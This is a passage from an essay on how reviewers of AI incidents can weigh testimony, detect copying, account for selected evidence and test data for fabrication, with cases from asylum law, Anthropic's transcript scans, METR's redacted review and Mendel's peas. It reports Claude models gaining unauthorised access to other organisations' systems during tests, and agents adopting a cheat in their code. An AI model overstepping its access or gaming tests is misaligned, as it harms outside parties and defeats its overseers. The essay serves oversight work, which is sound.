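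Even a slight chance that the witnesses were in contact removes much of the benefit of a second report. If there is a 1% chance that the second witness simply repeated the first, the probability that they are right about locker 417 falls from 93% to 53%. If the chance is 20%, the probability falls to 14%, hardly more than after one report. In the leaked document case, two records that give the same odd file size would be strong evidence if separate systems measured it, but nearly worthless if a program copied the figure from one record to the other.

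Lewis also held that each source needs some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour, another philosopher, disagreed, arguing in 1985 that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish their story even if no single report was evidence for it. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that this is impossible on the usual definition of independence, the one used for the two guards at the warehouse gate. A report that provides no evidence on its own has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of ones gives 1. Agreement among a hundred agents with no access to the relevant facts therefore provides no evidence either.

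Philosophers have questioned whether the usual definitions capture what BonJour meant, and *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that the impossibility result does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. This exception is useful in practice because if two accounts match on something that nobody asked about and neither source had a reason to invent, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. More likely, both sources observed the same thing or one copied the other.

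Another weak point in Lewis's argument is the assumption that false stories will differ from one another. The leaderboards show that language models often give the same wrong answers. People's false stories also tend to match when one lie is more convenient than the rest. For example, several managers might each decide, without speaking to one another, to blame the same junior employee.

### Shared mistakes and copied statements

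Shared mistakes help to distinguish copying from independent observation. If two accounts give the right date, both authors may have known it. If both give the same wrong date, the match must have another cause, such as copying, a common informant or a misleading clock. The facts don't explain shared wording either, because people can describe the same event in different words. If one writer in 50 misspells a word in a particular way, a copied text is 50 times as likely as an independent one to repeat the misspelling. Multiplying the ratios for several misspellings can overstate the evidence, though, because poor spellers make many of the same mistakes.

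US immigration law has had to turn this reasoning into a procedure. In the Second Circuit's *Mei Chai Ye v. United States Department of Justice* (2007), an asylum applicant from China described two forced abortions. The immigration judge remembered a similar application and marked 23 passages where the two had strikingly similar language and grammar, almost all in the same order. The applicant's lawyer, who also represented the other woman, first attributed the resemblance to the Chinese government's practices. The judge replied that many people might suffer the same persecution, but would not be expected to write about it in the same way.

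The judge put the chance of an accidental resemblance at perhaps one in a million. However, a tiny chance of coincidence does not mean a tiny chance of innocence, as the conviction of Sally Clark showed. The Second Circuit listed several innocent explanations that have nothing to do with coincidence:

- Both applicants may have put true information into the same template.
- They may have told their stories to the same scrivener, who wrote everything up in one rigid style.
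- A translator may have turned different accounts into similar ones.
- The other applicant may have copied this applicant's true story.

The court upheld the finding of fabrication because the judge had considered these possibilities, shown the applicant the marked passages and given her several chances to respond. It was less concerned about similar statements that one applicant submits on behalf of several supposed witnesses, since the applicant is usually their common source.

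Each of these explanations has a counterpart in an AI incident. A company may require every team to use the same report form, or one AI may write up the accounts of several honest employees, much as the scrivener did. Two copies of a model may choose the same phrases without contact, so identical wording is weaker evidence that one copied the other than it would be for two people.

In *Matter of R-K-K-* (2015), the Board of Immigration Appeals turned the Second Circuit's approach into three steps. The judge tells the applicant which similarities seem significant, gives him a reasonable opportunity to explain them, and then decides on all the evidence. In that case, an Indian applicant's statement closely matched one that his brother had used to win asylum. The statements shared misspellings and described arrests at the same times of the evening, though years apart. The applicant blamed a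 transcriber both brothers had used. That might explain the spelling, but his statement also had gaps where his brother's words seemed to be missing, and it used "we" and "us" for events he said had happened to him alone. His brother's statement used those words because it also concerned the brother's wife. These details indicated that the brother's statement came first. A careless transcriber could still have reused an old file, so the judge gave the applicant about three months to find him. The applicant never produced him, and the Board upheld the judge's finding that the applicant was not credible.

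Judges disagree about how much similar facts can count without similar wording. In *Singh v. Garland* (2024), a Ninth Circuit case, the government compared an Indian applicant's account with 20 others. In many of them, men in a car approached the applicant while he was putting up political posters, he was beaten with sticks, strangers rescued him, and police refused to take his complaint. The majority found these similarities insufficient because real persecution can follow a pattern and the government conceded that the wording differed. In *Singh v. Bondi* (2025), other judges on the same court upheld a finding of fabrication on similar facts, but in that case whole sentences matched a statement from another client of the same lawyer. All three judges also joined a separate opinion that called the earlier ruling wrong because copied language is one sign of a false account and should not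 be required to find one.

The separate opinion is more convincing for AI evidence, because Vaid's agents adopted a cheat while writing their own code, and a language model can reword a statement in seconds. But the majority in 2024 was right that broad similarities prove little. A reviewer who relies on facts alone therefore needs details that are specific, unnecessary to the story and unlikely to recur in honest accounts.

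Copying also does not show who was responsible for it, or that the events described never happened. In a later case, the Second Circuit held that an immigration judge could reasonably give similar affidavits little weight, but could not hold the similarity against the applicant who submitted them without finding that the applicant had fabricated their content. A reviewer can likewise count ten matching reports as one without accusing anyone.

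A person asked to explain the similarities must be able to examine the comparison. In the 2024 case, the government had removed names, places and dates from the other statements, so the applicant could not find out who had written them or why they resembled his own. The government also did not explain how it had chosen them. The Ninth Circuit observed that if officials had read a hundred statements and set aside eighty that were nothing like the applicant's, the remaining twenty would be very little evidence of whether his was true.

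## Finding out who selected the evidence

The Ninth Circuit's point about the twenty asylum statements applies to any file that an interested party compiles. Every item can be authentic and accurate and the file can still mislead, because the compiler chose what to include. Checking each item will not reveal this, so the reviewer has to find out how the items came to be in the file.

### Twenty clean runs

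Suppose a developer hands over transcripts of twenty runs in which an agent behaved well, and the reviewer is weighing whether the agent never misbehaves or misbehaves in 5% of its runs. If the reviewer drew the twenty at random, an agent that misbehaves 5% of the time would produce a clean set with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. An agent that never misbehaves would always produce one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.36, or about 2.8 to 1 in favour of the agent never misbehaving. That is modest evidence, enough to raise a 50% prior to 74%.

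If the developer picked the twenty runs from a pool of 1,000, they are almost no evidence of good behaviour. An agent that misbehaves 5% of the time would leave about 950 clean runs to choose from, and even one that misbehaves 95% of the time would leave about 50. Much less selection than this would still greatly weaken the evidence.

| How the developer arrived at twenty clean runs | Probability of managing it if the agent misbehaves in 5% of runs | Likelihood ratio for good behaviour |
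|---|---|---|
| Twenty runs, none left out | 36% | 2.8 |
| 21 runs, free to leave out one | 72% | 1.4 |
| 22 runs, free to leave out two | 91% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 runs, free to leave out 980 | Over 99.99% | 1.0 |

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A tester might discard one run in 21 because the agent did something odd, which the tester blamed on a faulty set-up.

A chosen sample becomes informative again if it covers most of a pool whose size the reviewer knows. If the developer shows 980 clean transcripts out of 1,000, at most 20 can be bad. An agent that misbehaves in 5% of runs would produce about 50 bad transcripts, and the chance that it would produce 20 or fewer is below one in 100,000.

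Selection also matters less when the claim is only that something happened. A critic who searches 1,000 transcripts and publishes the five worst has shown that the agent sometimes misbehaves, but those five are very weak evidence of how often it does.

### When silence is bad news

When someone has selected the evidence, an obvious response is to assume the worst about whatever is missing. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) worked out when this is reasonable, using the example of a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The salesman may conceal facts but cannot misstate them, because the buyer can check them or the law punishes lies.

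Suppose developers have each run a safety test scored from 1 to 10, and reviewers know this but haven't seen the scores. If reviewers treated silence as an average score of 5.5, every developer with a 6 or more would publish. Silence would then mean a score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. The average for silence would drop to 2, then to 1.5, until only developers with a score of 1 had nothing to gain by publishing.

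Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will give a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer thinking at least as well of the product as the facts warrant. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. Since a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, they are never too high either, and the salesman hides nothing that matters. Because the buyer assumes any missing fact is unfavourable, the salesman's best policy is full disclosure.

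The argument requires that disclosure cost nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom noted that a model could instead make the number of facts the salesman has uncertain and unverifiable, but did not pursue this. In later models of this kind, a salesman with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Suppose half of all agents are unsafe, and developers have run a decisive test on 60% of the safe agents and 60% of the unsafe ones, publishing only the good results. Out of 100 agents, 70 have no published result: 40 that were never tested, half of them unsafe, and 30 that were tested and failed. An agent with no published result therefore has a 71% chance of being unsafe. If the reviewer knew that every agent had been tested, the reviewer could be certain that an agent with no published result was unsafe.

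Similarly, we can infer less from a developer's silence if it routinely deletes logs or if disclosure has drawbacks. If a developer would withhold customers' messages whatever they contained, withholding them tells us nothing about their contents.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, like a reviewer facing thousands of transcripts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that nothing unreported is better than the worst fact reported. A reviewer shown test scores can then infer that no unreported score is higher than the lowest reported one, but if runs are simply clean or not, a reviewer shown only clean runs learns nothing about the rest, because no run can be better than clean.

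### Choosing the investigation

A subject that conceals nothing can still shape the evidence by deciding what to investigate and how. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor and the judge agree that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

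Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everybody. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, despite knowing that 70 are innocent.

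This investigation doesn't help the judge. She convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70 times out of 100. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence.

A developer that designs its own safety test is in much the same position as the prosecutor. Suppose 30% of systems are safe, and the test passes every safe system and 3/7 of unsafe ones. A reviewer who approves any system that is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe will then approve 60% of systems. No results are missing, so treating missing results as bad news would not help. The reviewer needs to estimate how often an unsafe system would pass. A failure on such a test, however, is strong evidence. In the model, the prosecutor's investigation never clears a guilty defendant, so a result that goes against the prosecutor is conclusive.

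A stricter standard also leads to better evidence. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% probable, the prosecutor could get only about three innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones, and the judge would decide about 97 of 100 cases correctly. This assumes the judge can see how the investigation works. A reviewer who knows less about a test than its designer may do worse than the judge.

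### How people choose and read selected evidence

The advocates in these models are one-sided, but a clever advocate may not look one-sided. The economist Wioletta Dziuda modelled advocates whose honesty the audience cannot observe, and found that they may include points against their own case to pass for honest advisers. A few admitted faults are therefore weak evidence of honesty, since an advocate could have included them to seem honest.

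Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, tested how ordinary people behave on both sides of this exchange. In their first study, 566 online participants imagined being journalists who wanted to report accurately and be a trusted source. Their article was about either a local political candidate or climate change. Each participant saw the views of 5, 10 or 15 interviewees. All but one of the interviewees were 90% to 96% confident in a claim, such as that humans cause climate change, and the other was 4% confident. Participants could include up to three interviewees in the article.

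Most participants included the dissenter, and they did so as often with fifteen interviewees as with five. The average confidence among the fifteen was 87%. Three interviewees including the dissenter would average 63%, and three without the dissenter 93%, so leaving the dissenter out would have given readers a more accurate picture. Among the five, the average was 75%, so including the dissenter was more accurate. Politically progressive participants left the dissenter out more often when the subject was climate change, while conservatives' choices did not depend on the subject.

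In the second study, 571 participants read an article that quoted two or three of these interviewees, with or without the dissenter. Readers most often judged the author to be biased when the dissenter was absent and impartial when the dissenter was present. Even so, they were more confident in the claim itself when the dissenter was absent, averaging 82.8% compared with 69.0%.

Perfors and colleagues suggest that suspicion led readers to discount the unanimous evidence. This could explain why 82.8% is lower than the interviewees' average of about 93%, but so could readers' earlier opinions, especially on climate change. Any discount was too small to reverse the effect of unanimity. This fits Heuer's view that a general caution about a source does little to reduce a report's influence. However, the participants were not investigators, and the article was imaginary.

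In the first study, people with nothing to gain still chose examples that misrepresented the whole. Perfors and colleagues could not establish why people favoured the dissenter. Some may have wanted to look impartial, and others to show the range of opinion. If a developer's summary includes three runs and one is bad, it therefore does not follow that a third of all the runs were bad. Perfors and colleagues propose summary statistics as a partial remedy.

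### Anthropic's transcript scans

Selection can also go wrong because the searchers are mistaken about where to look. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected.

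Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

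Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid the fourth incident, which it found and disclosed itself. The problem was the first scan's search rule, which depended on a belief about which tests could reach the internet, and the incidents happened because people were wrong about this.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

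This is much better evidence than the first scan, because it relied far less on anyone's idea of where the problem was. Finding the four known incidents again shows that the method can detect such cases, but four is a small sample. A scan that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about all four when it ran the scan, so they may have been easier to find than an incident of an unfamiliar kind. The second stage used a Claude model to judge Claude models, and the judge may share some of their blind spots.

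Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and has allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. METR can therefore examine evidence that Anthropic did not think relevant.

### What METR could not publish

Outside investigators may see far more than they can pass on. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. A small team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The assessment concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

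Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

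The published evidence is much less decisive than the conclusion. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public version. That may be true, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside reader cannot check which is right.

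Milgrom's rule gives little guidance here, because it is hard to say which missing findings would be unfavourable to the company. Rapid progress is commercially attractive, but it also brings a company closer to the limits in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A company protecting trade secrets would remove detailed figures whatever they showed, so the redactions are weak evidence about the speed-up. They mainly make readers rely on METR's judgement instead of forming their own.

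When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026) replied on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White declined to provide the missing information, conceded that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Access to a private version of a report can still expose selection in the public one. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below a factor of 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated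 a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed from it how close to 2 the estimate was.

### Questions to ask about selection

**How large was the full population?** The reviewer needs to know how many runs, logs or messages existed, including failed and abandoned runs, and how many are in the file. Twenty clean transcripts may be all there were or the best of 1,000, and the reviewer can't tell which by reading them.

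**What was the search rule?** A reviewer should ask what the search looked for, who or what carried it out, and whether anyone changed the rule after seeing results. Sampling what the search rejected also helps. If 300 randomly chosen rejects contain nothing relevant, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejects are relevant. This method can detect common problems but is unreliable for rare ones. Anthropic's first stage rejected about 472 million transcripts, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss a handful of serious incidents among them.

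**Who set the scope?** If the party under review chooses which period, systems and kinds of record to cover, it can leave out an incident without withholding anything the reviewer asked for. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They could therefore test the report's reasoning, but could hardly discover what Anthropic left out. A reviewer with more access should request some material that the party under review considers irrelevant.

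**What did the subject withhold, and could it have withheld more?** Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A right of veto still makes a set of published reviews weaker evidence, because readers cannot tell how many reviews the developer stopped. A statement about redactions removes part of this doubt. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

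When a subject refuses to answer, the reviewer should consider what an honest subject would lose by answering. A company may have good reason to withhold a transcript full of customer data, but it seldom has good reason to withhold the number of transcripts. If the reviewer knows that the company has that number and it refuses to give it, Milgrom's suspicion of silence is justified.

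## Testing data for signs of fabrication

A reviewer who has every result still needs to know whether the results were measured or invented. People who invent data usually know what average they want, but they imitate random variation badly. Fisher (1936) argues in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* that most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations, so invented data tend to match expected values more closely than genuine data do.

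Suppose a developer reports that a model passed 160, 161, 160, 159 and 160 tasks in five batches of 200. If the model passes 80% of such tasks and each batch contained new tasks chosen at random, the number of passes should average 160, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 5.7. Five results this close to 160 would occur about once in 11,000 attempts. But if the developer used the same 200 tasks each time, and the model nearly always passed and failed the same ones, scores this steady would be normal. A reviewer therefore has to know what should make the scores vary before judging that they vary too little.

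Invented data can also have the wrong correlations between columns, because someone who fills in each column plausibly can easily forget how the columns relate. The blog Data Colada discusses a psychology dataset in which ratings of shame and embarrassment, which normally rise and fall together, had a correlation of −0.27.

### Mendel's peas

Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was examining the work of Gregor Mendel, the monk who discovered the laws of inheritance by crossing peas between 1856 and 1863. Mendel's theory predicted that in certain crosses three seeds would be round for every wrinkled one. Among 7,324 seeds he counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, where the theory predicts 5,493 and 1,831. The chi-square statistic measures the misfit:

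χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831 = 0.26

If the theory is right and the seeds vary at random, χ² averages 1 for each degree of freedom (each count that is free to vary). Fisher checked whether the total was too small, whereas researchers normally check whether it is too large, which suggests that the theory is wrong.

| Mendel's experiments | Expected χ² (degrees of freedom) | Actual χ² | Probability of a worse fit |
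|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| One trait, 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 0.74 |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| Composition of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 | 0.9987 |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.32 | 0.95 |
| Examples of individual plants | 20 | 12.49 | 0.90 |
| Total | 84 | 41.61 | 0.99993 |

Most of these rows are unremarkable on their own, but they total 41.6, while honest data should average 84 with a standard deviation of 13. By Fisher's figures, the probability of a fit this close is 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, repeated the calculation and got about 3 in 100,000, or 2 in 100,000 when they simulated the experiments a million times.

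Fisher's other finding, that some of the results fit a slightly wrong prediction, is more awkward for Mendel. A plant with a dominant trait may be pure or hybrid, and Mendel expected twice as many hybrids as pure plants. For traits visible only in grown plants, he raised ten offspring from each plant and classed it as a hybrid if any of them showed the recessive trait. Each offspring of a hybrid has a 3/4 chance of not showing it, so about 5.6% of hybrids (0.75¹⁰) would be classed as pure. If Mendel used ten offspring throughout, the 1,073 plants he tested should have yielded about 675 apparent hybrids. Without a correction for the misclassified hybrids, the expected number is 715. Mendel reported 720, although nothing about the plants would have moved the count towards the uncorrected figure. Fisher put the chance of a count so far above 675 at one in 444.

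### Explanations that do not need a fraud

Fisher suggested that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected might have deceived him. In Discover's *Did Gregor Mendel Fabricate His Gene Data?*, the historian Gregory Radick credits Fisher with admitting that he had no independent evidence for this, and says he knows of none that has emerged since.

Mendel or a helper may also have classified discoloured or misshapen seeds in the theory's favour. Fisher objected that this could not explain the close fit in experiments that classified whole plants. According to Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022) in *Mendel*, the pea geneticist Weeden later found that the fit was most suspicious for the traits he considered hardest to classify. He also collected pea counts that other geneticists had published since 1927. The fit of these counts was not suspiciously close, which rules out the idea that peas naturally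 produce unusually regular ratios. Weeden thought biased scoring or falsification by an assistant was more likely than the alternatives.

Pires and Branco explain the fit by selective repetition. For each experiment they calculate a p-value, here the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least as bad. If the theory is right, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose Mendel repeated any experiment whose p-value fell below some level α and reported only the better of the two results. The probability that a reported p-value is at most x then becomes:

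x², if x is no more than α

(1 + α)x − α, if x is more than α

The value of α that best fits Mendel's data is 0.2, which means repeating the worst fifth of the experiments. Then 4% of the reported results would have a p-value below 0.2, instead of 20%. Under this model, a total χ² as low as Mendel's occurs about a third of the time. So repeating a modest share of experiments, which an experimenter might even think of as correcting mistakes, is enough to make an ordinary result look fabricated.

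The model shows that this could have happened, but there is little evidence that it did. Mendel mentioned further experiments without giving their figures, which supports the model. But when he described repeating a poor experiment, he gave both results.

Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, argue that Mendel's results need no special explanation. They argue that Mendel may have scored two traits on the same plants, in which case Fisher should not have added up the results as if they were independent. They also include four plants that Mendel described as extremes, such as one with 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled ones. Their total χ² is then 86 or 91, depending on how they treat one experiment, compared with an expected 88.

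The objection about independence is reasonable, but the new total is not persuasive. The four extreme plants contribute about 41 of it, whereas four typical plants would contribute about 4. Mendel picked the four extreme plants from more than 500 because they were extreme. Without them, a version of the total that allows for the misclassified hybrids is about 49 against an expected 84. Ellis and colleagues correctly reply that the other individual plants in the analysis were not a random sample either, but Fisher's total without any of those plants is 29 against an expected 64, an equally suspicious fit.

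After almost a century, the statistics show fairly convincingly that the published numbers are not a plain record of random results, but they do not show who was responsible or whether anyone meant to deceive. Mendel's laws are correct, so the suspicious data supported a true conclusion.

### Baseline tables in clinical trials

Mendel's critics needed his theory to know what to expect, but in a randomised clinical trial the expectation comes from the design. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so before treatment begins the groups should differ in age, weight and other characteristics only by chance. Most trial reports print these baseline figures in their first table.

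John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, developed a test based on this. For each baseline variable, he calculates the probability that random assignment would produce a difference at least as large as the one reported. He then combines the results into one p-value for the trial. Across many genuine trials, these combined values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values at one end mean the groups are too alike, and too many at the other end mean they are too different.

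In his lecture *Can we trust the data?*, Carlisle (2024) recalls that he devised the test because of the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. While reviewing 737 trials of drugs against nausea after surgery, Carlisle noticed that the number of patients with a given side effect was often identical across groups in Fujii's 68 trials. For instance, 3 of 40 patients had a headache in each of three groups, one given a placebo and two given a drug. At that rate of headaches, three groups would tie about 3% of the time, so one such result means little, but Carlisle saw the pattern in many of the trials. Another anaesthetist, Peter Kranke, had pointed out the problem in a letter published in 2000, but it did not prompt an investigation.

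In 2012 Carlisle published an analysis of the baseline tables in Fujii's trials. The figures deviated so far from the expected spread that honest trials would produce a deviation as large less than once in 10³³ analyses. An investigation followed, and journals have retracted 172 of Fujii's papers. Much of the strength of the evidence came from the number of trials, since a single baseline table seldom contains enough figures to show much.

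Carlisle then applied the test to 5,087 trials in eight journals. Retraction Watch (2017) reported that he used a cutoff of one in 10,000, which should flag about one trial by chance. He flagged about 2% of the trials.

### What the raw data add

Carlisle was also an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, where he could ask authors for individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 for which he did not (2%). He called a trial a "zombie" if he judged it to be very badly flawed, which applied to 26% of the trials with spreadsheets and 1% of those without.

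The comparison exaggerates what spreadsheets contribute, because Carlisle at first requested them only for trials that already looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal requested them routinely from authors in the countries that submitted the most manuscripts. A fairer comparison covers all trials submitted before and after that change. The share with spreadsheets rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Suspicion of particular trials cannot explain that rise. However, Carlisle made all these judgements himself, knowing which country each trial came from, and he acknowledges that this could have biased him. He also counted honest errors as false data.

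The baseline test would have missed most of the trials with false data, because 61 of the 73 had combined p-values above 0.01. The spreadsheets gave Carlisle far more to examine, and he found blocks of copied rows, repeated sequences and impossible values. In one trial, which the journal had already published, the copying became visible only after he sorted 536 rows by age, height and weight. He had to open three spreadsheets by the same authors together to see that some participants appeared in more than one trial, with their ages, heights or weights changed.

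A reviewer of an AI safety test should therefore ask for the task, time and score of every run, and for the results of related tests, even if the summary table looks ordinary. The developer's reply can also be informative. Authors told Carlisle that they had lost their data to a fire, an earthquake or border officials. Any of these explanations may be true, but a developer that reports a pass rate must once have had the individual results.

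### Impossible averages and matching spreads

A reviewer who has only a summary of the data can still check it with arithmetic, using a test that Nick Brown and James Heathers named GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). The test applies when every score is a whole number, because the total must then be a whole number too.

Suppose a report gives a mean score of 6.45 for 30 runs, each scored from 1 to 10 in whole points. The scores would have to add up to about 193.5, but their total must be a whole number. A total of 193 gives a mean of 6.43 and 194 gives 6.47, so no set of 30 scores has a mean that rounds to 6.45. With 30 scores, only 30 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so this check would catch about 70% of means that somebody made up without considering which endings are possible.

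An impossible mean proves that something in the report is wrong, but usually not what. If one run crashed and the report left it out of the average, the 29 remaining scores could total 187, and 187/29 rounds to 6.45. Half-points or a typing error could also explain it. For means printed to two decimals, the check cannot detect anything with 100 or more scores. It also cannot catch someone who invents a complete set of whole-number scores and calculates the mean correctly.

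The psychologist Uri Simonsohn looked instead at the spread of results. Sample standard deviations vary by chance, just as means do. If four groups of 15 people come from populations with a standard deviation of 10, each group's standard deviation will typically differ from 10 by nearly 2. All four would fall within 0.2 of one another only about once in 6,500 times. Simonsohn ran simulations of this kind on papers by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna. The trade publication RYOrtho reports that the groups had different means but uncannily similar standard deviations, and that in the raw data the gap between the highest and lowest values was almost the same in every condition.

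*Just Post It* (Simonsohn, 2013) describes this case and one other, both of which Simonsohn detected from published means and standard deviations alone. The raw data then ruled out innocent explanations, such as reporting errors or unusual distributions, and revealed further signs of fabrication. In the other case, the psychologist Dirk Smeesters had reported quiz scores for twelve groups, six of which he predicted would do well and six badly. Within each set of six, the averages were so similar that Simonsohn put the chance of this happening at about 21 in 100,000.

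That is weaker than the statistical evidence against Mendel, yet Simonsohn considered it a stronger case for fabrication. He explains on Data Colada that Mendel wanted his counts to match a ratio, so a biased choice of experiments or a generous reading of doubtful seeds could have produced the match without any invented data. Smeesters needed the high groups to score above the low ones, but he gained nothing from six low groups having nearly equal scores, so the usual ways of improving a result would not have produced them. For a reviewer, this means that regularity has more possible explanations when it helps the subject.

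According to *Just post it*, a summary from the social science transparency initiative BITSS, Simonsohn advises comparing suspected studies with similar ones by other authors, examining the raw data, and raising concerns privately with the suspected studies' authors, giving them ample time to answer. If suspicion remains, he would tell only the body responsible for investigating.

### False alarms

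Carlisle's test assumes that the variables in a baseline table are independent, but often they are not. If two groups happen to have nearly the same average height, they will probably have similar average weights too, so the second match adds little evidence. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, measured how much this matters in 568 trials indexed in February 2022. The test placed 7.9% of the trials in the range for unusually similar groups, where 5% would be expected by chance. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all the variables in each trial, the share fell to 3.3%, which removed the excess. The true correlations are unknown and surely differ between trials.

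Trials with groups that were too different were much more common, at 18.3% when chance should give 5%. Allowing for a correlation of 0.8 lowered the figure to 8.1%, still above 5%. One innocent cause is confusing the standard deviation with the standard error, a smaller figure that describes the precision of an average. This mistake could account for 23 of the 104 trials that were too different and 9 of the 45 that were too similar.

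Rounding can also make groups look too similar. For example, if a trial reports average ages in whole years, two groups of 100 patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years will show the same average about 27% of the time. Someone who treats the printed figures as exact will see too many perfect matches. Carlisle's method uses simulation to allow for this, and Klang and Olsson found no significant difference between trials that reported more and fewer decimal places.

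One false alarm was PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. Its combined p-value was below 10⁻²¹, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* was investigating every trial it had published with a value below 0.01. The investigation found errors in the randomisation. At one site, researchers had assigned diets by clinic instead of by patient, and elsewhere they had put members of the same household in the same group. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version in 2018. Carlisle says every other case he had detected before 2020 involved deceit.

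The test correctly found a departure from random assignment, but a careless procedure had caused it. As with the matching asylum statements, ruling out coincidence did not rule out an innocent cause. For this reason, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* advises against suggesting fraud based only on published data. Such data can show that a paper is unreliable, but finding out why takes an investigation.

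Simonsohn himself objected when another psychologist, Gregory Francis, applied a test for results that are "too good to be true". Francis examined papers that reported several successful experiments. If each of five experiments had a 60% chance of success, all five would succeed only 8% of the time, so a paper with five successes and no failures has probably left something out. Francis concluded that readers should not rely on such papers.

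Simonsohn thought this conclusion did not follow. Most researchers leave some failed experiments unpublished, so showing that a particular author did so is neither surprising nor proof that the reported effect is absent. Readers need to know how much the missing results would change the estimate. He also complained that Francis had published criticisms of the papers that failed the test without accounting for those that passed. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about the twenty asylum statements. A reviewer who tests 200 honest files with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about two, and should report all 200, not just the flagged ones.

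### Datasets fabricated by language models

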